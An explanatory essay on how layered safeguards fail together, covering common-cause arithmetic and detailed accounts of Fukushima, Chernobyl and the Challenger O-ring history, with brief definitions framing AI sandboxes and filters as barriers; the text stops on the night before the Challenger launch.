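# How containment of hazardous technology fails: overconfidence, weak testing and human error, from reactors to AI systems

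## How containment is meant to work, and why barriers fail together

Containment means everything that keeps a hazard within set limits. A hazard is anything that can do serious harm if it gets loose, such as the heat and radiation of a reactor core, the germs in a laboratory, a moving car, or the actions that software can take on other people's computers. Engineers rarely rely on a single safeguard, so they combine walls and valves with alarms, written rules, tests before start-up and operators who keep watch. Accidents still happen, and public inquiries into the worst of them have recorded in detail what the people in charge believed, what they had tested, which warnings reached them and what they did under pressure. The record is long for reactors, spacecraft and medical machines, and short but growing for AI systems.

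A microwave oven illustrates the basic terms. The hazard is radiation that can burn flesh, and the containment is everything that keeps the radiation inside the oven. Each safeguard is a barrier, including the steel casing, the metal mesh in the door and the manual's warning not to run the oven with a bent door. Another barrier is an interlock, a device that prevents a dangerous action until set conditions are met. In a microwave, the interlock is a switch behind the latch that cuts the current whenever the door is open.

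Suppose this switch has jammed in the "closed" position. Nobody notices, because most people wait for the bell before they open the door. The jammed switch is a latent flaw, a defect that goes unnoticed until other events make it matter. One evening somebody opens the door while the oven is running, and a second switch cuts the power. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused an accident but did not. The owner may conclude that the oven is safe because the backup worked, or that it has only one working switch left. Both conclusions fit the event, but only the second leads to a repair.

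An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data rather than following rules that somebody wrote out. An agent is a model connected to software tools, so that it can run commands, open web pages and work through a task over many steps. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. When an evaluation involves risky actions, developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep a program's actions from reaching other systems. A model released to the public usually comes with filters, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block those that look dangerous. Sandboxes, filters and employees who read the logs are all barriers in the same sense as the oven door.

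### Defence in depth and the slices of cheese

Nuclear engineers borrowed a military phrase, defence in depth, for the use of several barriers so that the failure of one does not release the hazard. The International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Safety of Nuclear Power* (1992), written by one of its advisory groups, describes the strategy as a series of protective barriers plus further means of keeping those barriers intact. For instance, the steel vessel around the fuel is a barrier, and pumps protect it by stopping the fuel from melting through. The group counted working practices as well as hardware as part of the strategy.

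It also set targets. An existing plant should suffer severe core damage without effects off the site no more than once in 10,000 years, and an accident that calls for protective measures beyond the fence no more than once in 100,000. The factor of ten between the two figures is, roughly, the credit that the group gave to the outer barriers for holding after the inner ones had gone. Up to 1992 the plants that used water both to cool the core and to sustain the reaction had suffered one severe accident, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in about 5,000 reactor-years. The group judged this acceptably close to the target. (The category leaves out Chernobyl, whose reactor used graphite.)

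The best-known picture of how barriers fail together is the Swiss cheese model by the British psychologist James Reason. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, an article about how medical staff understand the model, describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm following when they all line up by chance. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) traces how the model developed in stages over about ten years, with direct influence from Reason's collaborator John Wreathall. The model then spread widely. In 2000, the safety expert Ronald Westrum told a US government committee about a conference where six speakers in a row had shown Swiss cheese diagrams.

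Reason (2000), in *Human error*, argued against the habit of explaining an accident by finding the person who slipped. He observed that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns, so that the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is on duty. If that is right, dismissing the operator leaves the hole where it was. The holes also come from different places in an organisation. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, a review of such pictures, explains that Reason distinguished active failures, which are errors or violations by front-line workers, from latent ones, such as a poor management decision or a flawed design. A latent flaw can sit in its slice for years, which prolongs the danger but also gives inspectors time to find it.

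The picture has a weakness, which is its assumption that the holes line up by chance. If the holes in each slice open at random and independently of those in the other slices, several mediocre barriers together make one superb barrier. Much of the confidence that people place in defence in depth comes from this reasoning.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Take three barriers, each of which fails once in every 100 times that it has to work. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same occasion is the product of the separate chances:

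0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

In the oven, the same plastic hook on the door might work both switches. If the hook breaks off and stays in the latch, both switches register a closed door even when the door is open, so the second switch gives no protection when it is needed. Engineers call the failure of several barriers through one shared cause a common-cause failure. The simplest way to include it in the calculation is the beta-factor model, which the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests. In this model, a share β (beta) of each barrier's failures comes from causes that disable every barrier at once, and the rest, 1 − β, comes from causes that affect one barrier alone.

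Let β be 5%. The steps are then as follows.

- The shared part is 5% of 0.01, which is 0.0005. When this cause strikes, all three barriers fail together, so there is nothing to multiply.
- The separate part is 95% of 0.01, which is 0.0095 for each barrier. These failures are independent, and 0.0095 × 0.0095 × 0.0095 is about 0.00000086.
- The sum is about 0.000501, or one in 2,000.

The arrangement is some 500 times more likely to fail than the simple multiplication suggested, although 95% of each barrier's failures are still perfectly independent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the 5%. The effect of adding barriers is stranger still:

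| Number of barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |

A third barrier adds very little protection, and a fourth has almost no further benefit. (It may even do harm by making the plant harder to understand, a worry that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed into normal accident theory.) Making each barrier ten times more reliable, with β unchanged, reduces the overall failure probability only tenfold, to one in 20,000, whereas it would fall a thousandfold if the barriers were independent. To get the probability of a shared failure down to the original one in a million without improving the barriers themselves, the designer would have to lower β to 0.01%, so that only one barrier failure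 in 10,000 had a shared cause.

When a near miss reveals that one of three barriers has failed, the chance that the other two have failed as well is one in 10,000 if the barriers fail independently, but about one in 20 if 5% of failures affect all three at once (β = 5%).

The model is crude because it assumes a shared cause disables every barrier or none, whereas a real one may disable two and spare the third. β is also hard to estimate, since the events that would reveal it are rare. These limitations don't change the direction of the result, which probabilistic safety assessments of nuclear plants support. In those assessments, common-cause failures are the main reason redundant systems are unavailable. The harder problem is that analysts can assign values only to shared causes they have thought of and are willing to take seriously.

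### Fukushima, 2011

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, on Japan's Pacific coast, had six reactors. Its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared it for a tsunami of up to 5.7 metres, according to the news service Japan Press (2011).

In 2008 TEPCO calculated a figure much larger than 5.7 metres. A government research body, the Earthquake Headquarters, had said that a great earthquake could occur anywhere along the ocean trench between Sanriku in the north and the Boso peninsula near Tokyo. There was no record of a large one in the stretch off Fukushima, so TEPCO took the model of a magnitude 8.3 earthquake that had struck off Sanriku in 1896, moved it down the trench and calculated the resulting tsunami. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) gives the results as 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the plant's water intakes and a flood height of up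 to 15.7 metres on the south side of the ground where the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood. Another trial calculation, based on new research into the Jogan tsunami of 869, gave 7.8 to 8.9 metres.

TEPCO did not protect the plant against the larger wave while it investigated further, but Japan Press was a little unfair to write that the company then "did nothing". In June 2009 TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, whose method the whole industry used, to work out a proper model of such an earthquake. It also searched the coast for sediment from the Jogan tsunami. It found some at altitudes of up to about four metres in the north of the prefecture and none in the south, and took the mismatch with the calculation as a reason for more research. The company meant to cover tsunami safety in the final report of a wider safety review. It had published no date for that report, but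 its internal plan in December 2010 was to submit it between fiscal years 2011 and 2015. Kageyama (2012), in *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*, reported for the Associated Press that regulators and utility officials met on 7 March 2011 to discuss a worst-case scenario.

The earthquake came four days later, at 14:46 on 11 March. Units 1, 2 and 3 were running and shut down automatically, as they should. A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, so it still needs cooling. The shaking had cut the plant off from the grid, and the emergency diesel generators started, also as they should. The tsunami arrived less than an hour later. Mizokami (2014), in *TEPCO's Activities on the Investigation of Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, puts its height at 15 metres.

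Most of the generators and the electrical switchgear were in basements or on ground floors, and seawater flooded them at the same time. The plant had several ways to get water into a reactor. TEPCO lists the regular feedwater lines, an emergency cooling system, and improvised routes through the control-rod hydraulics, the condensate lines and the fire-protection pipes. It says the loss of power eventually disabled all of them. The fuel in three reactors melted. The flood also disabled the instruments, so the operators had little indication of the plant's condition. One air-cooled emergency generator, on higher ground beside Unit 6, kept running and supplied enough power to keep Units 5 and 6 safe.

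The barriers at Units 1 to 4 had a modest β for broken pumps and stuck valves, but a β close to 100% for a wave higher than the ground they stood on. More pumps of the same kind in the same basements would not have helped, while one generator in a different place, with a different kind of cooling, saved two reactors. An IAEA mission to Japan found "insufficient defence-in-depth provisions for tsunami hazards". SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report* quotes the agency's later recommendation that all layers should have enough "independence, redundancy, diversity and protection" that no single hazard can challenge them all at once; of these four qualities, Fukushima already had only redundancy.

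### Whether anyone could have known

In July 2012, an independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and found that the operator and the regulators could have foreseen its direct causes. It traced the root causes more to the relations between the operator, the regulators and the government than to the competence of any individual.

TEPCO had published its defence two weeks earlier. It argued that the 2008 figure rested on a hypothetical earthquake in a place with no record of one, and that the people concerned thought the resulting height "unrealistic". It also said that no institute in Japan had expected a magnitude 9 rupture across several zones at once, and that the event "far surpassed our knowledge".

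TEPCO has a fair point that the earthquake was unexpected, since the government's own earthquake researchers said much the same afterwards. But the company did not need to foresee that earthquake to prepare for the flood, because its own calculation had produced a flood of about the same height from a much smaller earthquake. A study group set up in 2006 by the regulator and a sister body had also found that many electrical and motor-driven systems would stop working if the sea stood one metre above the ground level of the main buildings. TEPCO's report calls this result unsurprising and says it inspired a trainee at headquarters to choose larger-than-expected tsunamis as a training theme. TEPCO's defence is that none of these studies considered how probable such a wave was. That is true, but the main error seems to have been that the company treated this unknown probability as zero.

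In October 2012 TEPCO changed its position. Its reform task force, led by the company's president, said that "it was possible to take action" on the earlier tsunami estimates. CBS News' *Japan utility* reported that the company now said it had known improvements were needed and had feared the political, economic and legal consequences of making them. DW quoted the reform document on a "latent fear that plant shutdown would be required" until new measures were in place. Companies rarely admit so openly to production pressure, in which schedule, cost or competition weighs against caution.

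### Belief, test and act

Three different things went wrong before the wave came, and they recur in other industries often enough to be worth keeping apart.

One problem was a wrong belief about the hazard. TEPCO's staff knew that the industry's standard method gave tsunami heights averaging about twice the highest on record. They thought this was an ample margin, but the record covered only the past few centuries on one coast.

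Japanese utilities also used a test that could not reveal the fault. From 1994 to 2002 they drew up measures for severe accidents with the help of probabilistic safety assessment, which traces the sequences of failures that could damage the core and estimates how likely each sequence is. When that work began, the method covered failures that start inside a running plant, such as a burst pipe. TEPCO says there was no established way to do the same for tsunamis. A plant could therefore pass the assessment with its generators in a basement beside the sea, and a good result was no evidence that it could withstand a flood. Someone who sees only the result of such a test cannot tell whether the assessors checked for a fault and found none, or had no way to check for it.

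The last was a wrong act or omission by people. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) repeats a standard distinction between errors of commission, which are incorrect or unnecessary actions, and errors of omission, which are failures to do something required. TEPCO's error was an omission that lasted from 2008 to 2011.

These three can be hard to tell apart. After the October statement, it is hard to say how far "unrealistic" reflected an honest belief about waves and how far a wish to avoid shutdowns. Human error is the hardest of the three to define. Xiao and colleagues cite estimates that it accounts for 50% to 90% of accidents, depending on the industry, but warn that the label tends to hide the underlying causes. How much human error an investigator finds depends largely on how far back they look. The IAEA mission thought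 the staff at Fukushima had managed the accident as well as possible under the circumstances, so an inquiry confined to the days after the wave might have found little human error. The decision that mattered most had been made nearly three years earlier, by people in an office who had only a number on paper and faced no emergency.

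## Chernobyl, 1986: a safety test on a reactor its operators did not understand

Unlike TEPCO's managers, the operators at Chernobyl had only about an hour to act, in the middle of the night, and nobody had told them about their reactor's most dangerous property. For several years most of the world believed they had caused the accident by breaking the rules. Investigators later withdrew much of that verdict, so Chernobyl is a good test of what "human error" explains.

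The Chernobyl power station, about 100 kilometres north of Kiev in the Soviet Union, had four Soviet-designed RBMK reactors. The fourth exploded at about 01:24 on 26 April 1986. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), 31 plant workers and emergency responders died, and 135,000 people had to leave the zone within 30 kilometres. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) wrote that report, usually called INSAG-1, in the week after it heard the Soviet account. The group revised its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7. An annex contains the work of a Soviet commission under the engineer Nikolai Steinberg, which had studied the control-room logs and the plant's computer data.

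### A gap of one minute

At Chernobyl, as at Fukushima, diesel generators were meant to power the cooling pumps if the station lost its connection to the grid. Chernobyl's diesels took over 60 seconds to reach full speed, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2016). The designers proposed using the turbine to cover this delay. A turbine keeps spinning for a while after the steam stops, so its generator might power the pumps until the diesels were ready.

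This idea was included in the design as a safety feature before anyone had shown that it worked. In a 1982 test on Unit 3, the slowing generator couldn't supply adequate current for long enough. Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without any such test. Engineers modified the equipment and tried again in 1984 and 1985. David Mosey, in a book extract in Nuclear Engineering International, writes that the voltage fell too quickly in 1985, so the 1986 test was meant to try out new voltage regulators.

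The Steinberg commission saw nothing wrong with the main idea of the test, but objected that people had treated the test as purely electrical even though it changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with protection systems. The rules did not require the station to get approval from the reactor's designers or the regulator. The people who wrote the plan did not know how the reactor would behave in the conditions the test would create.

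### The night of the test

The operators began to lower the power at 01:06 on 25 April, ahead of a maintenance shutdown. They were to run the test on the way down, at 700 to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of heat. Full power was 3,200 MW. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. At the same hour the grid controller in Kiev asked them to wait. Another power plant was late in starting up, according to a 1991 account in Nuclear Engineering International by Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, who had written the test plan and was in charge that night. Unit 4 went on supplying electricity at half power until 23:10, with its emergency cooling still off.

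Because of the delay, the crew that came on shift at midnight ran the test instead of the crew originally assigned to it. Mosey thinks the effect of this is debatable but that "it cannot have helped matters".

At 00:28, while an operator was switching from one automatic control system to another, the power dropped from about 500 MW to about 30. Nobody has established why. The drop caused a build-up of xenon, a gas that forms as a by-product of the chain reaction and absorbs neutrons, the particles that keep the reaction going. At high power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. After the drop, xenon kept forming but fewer neutrons were there to destroy it, so it accumulated and suppressed the reaction. To raise the power again, the operators had to pull out control rods, which also absorb neutrons. They pulled out nearly all of them, and by 01:03 they had steadied the reactor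 at 200 MW.

It is hard to say whether the operators were allowed to restore the power. The rules relied on the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorber still inside the core. Below 26 rods the operators needed the chief engineer's permission, and at 15 they had to shut down. To restart after a short shutdown from less than half power, they needed a margin of 30, and at midnight they had 24. But the same rules let them restore the power if it had only been reduced and had not gone below the "minimum controllable" level, which no document clearly defined.

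Dyatlov decided to run the test at 200 MW, far below the planned power. According to most accounts, xenon kept the crew from raising the power further, but Dyatlov maintained that 200 MW was enough. To prepare for the test, the operators switched on the two standby pumps, so all eight were running. They also blocked the signal that would have shut the reactor down when the second turbine stopped, so they could repeat the test if necessary.

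At 01:23:04 the operators cut the steam to the turbine. Over the next 36 seconds the pumps slowed, the water flow fell by 10 to 15%, and the automatic controls compensated. At 01:23:40 the shift supervisor, Akimov, had the operator Toptunov press the emergency shutdown button, which sends all the rods into the core. Three seconds later alarms showed that the power had passed 530 MW and was rising too fast. Estimates of the peak range from about 100 to 400 times full power.

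The fuel broke up and burst the tubes that held it. The space around the core could withstand the steam from about two burst tubes, but many more burst. The steam lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, which tore the remaining tubes apart, and the control rods jammed about halfway down. A single surge disabled both the shutdown system and the containment, so defence in depth failed through a common cause.

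### Why steam raised the power

Each uranium nucleus that splits releases a few neutrons, which can split other nuclei once something has slowed them down. In most Western reactors the cooling water slows them, so the reaction stops if the water boils away. In the RBMK, graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, and the water affected the reaction mainly by absorbing them. When water turned to steam it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power rose and more water boiled. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and a reactor in which more steam strengthens the reaction has a positive void coefficient.

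More steam raises the reactor's power, and hotter fuel counteracts this. Near full power, the plant's measurements showed that the reactor corrected rises in power itself. At low power it did not, because the same rise creates many times more steam by volume. The designers had made no calculations for operation below half power.

The designers had also misjudged the size of the effect. Reactivity measures the tendency of a chain reaction to grow or shrink, and is zero when the power is steady. A small fraction of the neutrons appear after a delay, which gives control rods and operators time to act. Once reactivity exceeds that fraction, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, far too fast for anyone to control. The designers calculated that, as all the water turned to steam, reactivity would rise to twice this threshold and then fall below zero, shutting the reactor down. Calculations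 from 1980 onward showed reactivity reaching five times the threshold, with no shutdown.

### Why the shutdown rods did the same

Each control rod had a 4.5-metre length of graphite hanging beneath its absorbing section. The graphite kept water out of the channel when the rod was up, so that withdrawing the rod had more effect. With the rod fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre-high core, with 1.25 metres of water both above and below it.

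When the rod started down, the absorber entered at the top and weakened the reaction there. At the bottom, graphite pushed out water, which absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there grew stronger. The rods moved at 0.4 metres per second, so it took about three seconds to push out the 1.25 metres of water and 18 seconds to insert a rod completely. In such a large core, with xenon concentrated in the middle, the top and bottom behaved almost like separate reactors, and a strong reaction at the bottom could run away on its own.

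A few rods starting from the top would have done little harm. On 26 April almost all of them started there. Calculations made after the accident show how much the margin mattered:

| Margin before shutdown | Effect of the emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | Reactivity falls strongly |
| About 15 rods, the permitted minimum | Reactivity falls only a little in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | Reactivity is higher for the first eight seconds |

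The margin just before the test was 8 rods. Engineers calculated this afterwards from the tapes, using a computer at another power station. The crew had no gauge that showed the margin directly. Their own computer was about 50 metres from the control desk and, according to INSAG, needed 10 to 15 minutes for each calculation.

### What the designers knew

Specialists had known about the rod effect since late 1983, when physicists discovered it while starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor later destroyed in the accident. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which had scientific responsibility for the RBMK, warned that a more thorough analysis would probably reveal "other dangerous situations". In 1984 the chief design organisation told all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely, but the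 limit never entered the operating rules. INSAG found a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

The operators knew the 15-rod minimum but not its most important purpose. They understood it as a way to keep the power even across a core nearly 12 metres wide, and their instructions did not connect it with the emergency button. People would also naturally assume that a shutdown system has more capacity when more rods are out and ready to drop.

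There had been other warnings. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 led a commission to recommend a lower void coefficient, different rods and a faster shutdown system, but the industry had done little of this by 1986. In a second article in Nuclear Engineering International, in 1995, Dyatlov recalled that operators had sometimes seen alarms for excess power just after an emergency shutdown. They took them for false alarms because they could not explain them. If he was right that these were real surges, operators had seen signs of the shutdown system malfunctioning several times. Treating such signals as ordinary comes close to what Diane Vaughan, writing about Challenger, called the normalization of deviance.

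### The verdict of 1986 and its revision

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation under the chemist Valery Legasov presented its findings to the IAEA in Vienna. It attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the staff and left out the rod effect. The report impressed its audience, and Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called it "very frank". Days before the meeting, an IAEA safety analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* had concluded that the accident "certainly was human error".

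INSAG accepted the account but warned that its own report was unlikely to be correct in every detail. It could not check the rules the operators had supposedly broken. Some Soviet specialists knew the account was wrong. Five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, a researcher at the Kurchatov Institute, blamed the design in a letter to his director. The institute then compared 13 possible explanations with the recorded data, and only the one involving the rods fitted.

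Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the design institutes refused to give his commission the recordings. Its members found the material in the evidence from the criminal case, which lay in a separate room at the Supreme Court because it was radioactive. What they found there changed INSAG's position on most of the charges:

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | INSAG's position in 1992 |
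|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 MW, against the rules | No such rule existed |
| They let the power drop to 30 MW by mistake | Apparently no operator error; cause unknown |
| They disconnected the emergency cooling | The chief engineer had approved it, as the rules allowed; it had no effect on the accident |
| They blocked the shutdown signal linked to the turbines | Procedures required this at low power; the signal might itself have destroyed the reactor |
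| They disabled the shutdown for low water in the steam drums | They did not; protection at a lower water level remained active |
| They ran with too small a reactivity margin | True, and more dangerous than INSAG had realised; they probably did not know the figure |

INSAG still thought that the operators' critical actions were "most ill judged". They had left the emergency cooling off for hours of ordinary operation unrelated to the test. They had put the control rods where even well-designed ones could not have stopped the reaction quickly. INSAG most strongly condemned their decision to change the test on the spot and carry on when they could not reach the planned power.

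### Dyatlov's objection

Dyatlov had obvious reasons to dispute this. He had designed the test, chosen the power level and spent almost four years in prison for the result. In his 1995 article he argued that the emergency system caused the accident rather than merely worsening it. By his account, the crew pressed the button in calm conditions because the work was finished, and the reactor would also have exploded if they had cancelled the test at the last moment and pressed the same button. He also said that the 700 MW in the plan was not a safety limit. He had written it in because he expected to check some safety valves beforehand, which would have taken a lot of steam.

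The recordings support the core of this, since they show no rise in power while the turbine slowed down, and the alarms came after the crew pressed the button. The Steinberg commission found nothing before that moment that called for intervention, though it could not establish why they pressed it. INSAG was more cautious and thought that steam from the slowing water flow had probably contributed. It did not consider the exact trigger very important, because several design weaknesses could have led to much the same accident.

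Dyatlov is less convincing about the margin. He admitted that the staff had missed its fall from 15 rods to 8, and wrote that they had "7 rods on their conscience". He then calculated that the missing rods had raised the reactivity available from steam by only 0.14%, when the design already allowed 2.5 to 3%. This may well be right, but it leaves out the effect on the shutdown system. On the commission's figures, pressing the emergency button would have slowed the reaction weakly at 15 rods, but at 7 it sped the reaction up. *Three Decades after Chernobyl* (Muellner, 2019), a review of the technical and human causes, concludes that the accident would not have occurred if the crew had kept to the rules on the margin.

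The lapse was therefore important but not reckless. The crew broke a limit they knew about, but they had no gauge to show them in time that they had done so, and nobody had told them that the shutdown system depended on their staying within it.

### Hindsight and blame

People who know how an accident happened tend to judge the operators as if they had known it too. The supposed ban on running the reactor below 700 MW is an unusually clear example. Soviet experts mentioned the limit to INSAG in conversation, and INSAG-1 presented it as a restriction in the operating procedures. In 1992 the group wrote that "after the fact" it was clear that such a ban should have applied. People learned from the accident that low power was dangerous, then blamed the operators for not having acted on that knowledge.

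One way to correct for hindsight is to set aside what people learned only from the explosion and see which criticisms of the crew remain. The criticism that they improvised still holds, because even someone who knows no reactor physics can see that a crew should stop when a test has departed so far from its plan. But it is doubtful that a pause would have achieved much, because the crew would have had to ask designers who had never calculated how the reactor behaved at that power.

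The designers should be judged by the same standard, and they come out worse. By the end of 1984 they had measurements of the rod effect, a written warning and several proposed remedies. Within a month and a half of the accident, the authorities announced a list of technical improvements, which the Steinberg commission took as evidence that the designers had long understood what needed fixing. Hindsight can mislead here too. One analysis that the commission quotes calls such an accident "inevitable", although only one of the 15 reactors of this type that the Soviet Union had brought into operation exploded.

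The evidence suggests that different operators would not have produced a different result, which makes "human error" in the control room a poor explanation. Soviet psychologists compared the Chernobyl staff with those at other nuclear plants and found them "no better, but no worse". The commission also described how the same situation could have arisen without any mistake by the staff, which is an extreme form of Reason's argument about recurrent patterns. If an automatic system had reduced the reactor from full power, with a permitted margin of 26 rods, to 200 or 300 MW, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 about an hour later. Any attempt to shut down could then have repeated the accident.

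Blaming the design still means blaming people because, as Muellner observes, designers make mistakes, and so do the officials who approve their work. People usually apply the label "human error" to whoever acted last, and it is hard to remove. Steinberg thinks the first account of the accident persisted because it was widely publicized and easy to follow, while INSAG-7 circulated mainly among specialists. Despite their own warning about the label, Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that operators at Chernobyl "violated safety protocols and misjudged the reactor's stability".

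### Putting numbers on error under stress

The crew's workload was extreme. At low power the reactor's internal instruments were of little use, and INSAG estimated that an operator might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, relying mainly on experience and intuition. It seems obvious that people make more mistakes in such conditions, but it is hard to say how many more.

The best-known attempt to quantify human error is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US nuclear regulator. An analyst divides a job into steps, gives each step a basic probability of error, and multiplies that probability by factors for conditions such as stress.

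In an invented example, an operator gets one adjustment in 1,000 wrong when calm, and stress makes errors five times as likely.

- Calm, the operator makes on average one error in an hour of 1,000 adjustments. The chance of an hour without any error is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%.
- Under stress, the average is five errors an hour. The chance of an hour without any error is 0.995 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.7%.

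No one, calm or not, will work faultlessly at this pace, even if the plant depends on it. The calculation also treats errors as independent, but stress usually affects everyone in the room at once, and colleagues who share a wrong idea about the reactor tend to miss the same mistake.

The input figures are the weak point. Xiao and colleagues list scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations. Severe emergencies are rare, and it is hard to make a simulator as frightening as a real accident. A multiplier for stress is therefore better treated as an informed opinion than as a measured constant, and a risk estimate that depends heavily on one should have a wide margin of uncertainty.

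Better data would not have helped much with the last action at Chernobyl. An analyst using such a method would have estimated how likely Toptunov was to press the wrong button, or to press the right one too late. He pressed the right one on his supervisor's order, so the analysis would have counted his action as a success.

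## Challenger, 1986: past success taken as proof of safety

The engineers who worked on the space shuttle's booster rockets had known about the flaw that destroyed Challenger for more than eight years, whereas nobody had told the operators at Chernobyl about the flaw in their reactor. The engineers measured the damage after many flights, but because the shuttle always returned safely, their managers came to treat the damage as normal.

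NASA flew the space shuttle, a reusable spacecraft, 24 times between April 1981 and January 1986 without losing a crew. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle *Challenger* took off on the 25th flight. Hot gas leaked through a joint in its right booster, and the craft broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Report to the President* (1986) remains the fullest account of what people knew and did beforehand.

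### The joint and its two rings

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle for its first two minutes. Morton Thiokol built them in Utah, supervised by NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each was a steel tube in four segments, which workers stacked and joined at the launch site. At each of these "field joints", a tongue on the upper segment fitted into a groove on the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, about 7 millimetres thick and more than 11 metres around, closed the gap between the steel faces. Putty on the inside shielded the rings from the burning fuel.

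At ignition, the gas was supposed to push the putty outward, compressing the air in front of it, and that air would press the primary ring into the gap. If the primary failed, the secondary ring was supposed to seal the joint. The designers also expected the rising pressure to squeeze the joint tighter.

In 1977 Thiokol filled a casing with water at about one and a half times the working pressure, and the joint opened. The joint was stiffer than the wall of the tube, so the wall bulged and the joint's steel faces moved apart by as much as 1.3 millimetres. The rubber ring therefore had to spring back within a fraction of a second to follow the widening gap. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged and wrote two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed. The commission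 found no reply to either. One ring manufacturer told Ray that the design seemed to require the ring to do more than it was meant to do.

Both rings could fail from the same cause, because the opening of the joint made it harder for the primary ring to seal and could also lift the secondary ring off the steel. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the pressure passed 40% of its maximum, and reclassified the joint as having no backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters waived the rule in March 1983. Many managers still counted on the secondary ring. Glynn Lunney, who ran the shuttle programme at the time, told the commission he had thought there would be two working seals except when the parts fitted unusually badly.

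### How damage became acceptable

Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After each flight, ships recovered the boosters from the sea and engineers took them apart.

| Flight | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | The first erosion of a primary ring, 1.3 mm deep | Left it out of the review before the next flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | Accepted it: they calculated a maximum of 2.3 mm, and a ring with 2.4 mm missing had sealed in the laboratory |
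| 15th, January 1985, the coldest launch so far | Soot beyond the primary ring in two field joints; the first sign of heat on a secondary ring | Called it "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 17th, April 1985 | A primary ring at the nozzle that had never sealed and had lost 4.3 mm; its secondary had lost 0.8 mm | Imposed a formal constraint on launching, then waived it for six flights in a row |

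Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed the constraint and signed the waivers. He agreed with a commissioner that NASA had relaxed its standard for flying as the damage grew, at least for the ring that never sealed.

The safety margins were smaller than they sounded. The calculated maximum erosion was 2.3 millimetres and the tested limit was 2.4, a margin of about 5%. Later a ring sealed with 3.2 millimetres missing, and Mulloy compared this with the worst erosion seen in a field joint, 1.3 millimetres, to get a safety factor of about two and a half. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, rejected this kind of reasoning in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, he wrote, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, because the beam was not supposed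 to crack and the design has therefore failed.

One of the safety checks made matters worse. After assembly, technicians blew air between the two rings to make sure they sealed. The air also blew holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes focused the hot gas into jets that burned the primary ring. The engineers knew this but still raised the test pressure, because at low pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing. They found one damaged field joint in the first nine flights. After they raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half the flights had such damage.

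By the summer of 1985 some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, warned his vice president in July that a leak in a field joint could cost lives. In August Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters. Feynman (1987), in a lecture about the inquiry, pointed out that the briefing contradicted itself by calling the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical" while advising that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol set up a team to redesign the seal, but one manager began his October progress report with the word "HELP!", as the team was struggling to get support from the rest of the company.

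In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the commission asked the engineer Brian Russell why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, somebody at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy said later that this was a clerical error.

### The night before the launch

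On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch might be about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C). That evening the engineers held a telephone conference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida.

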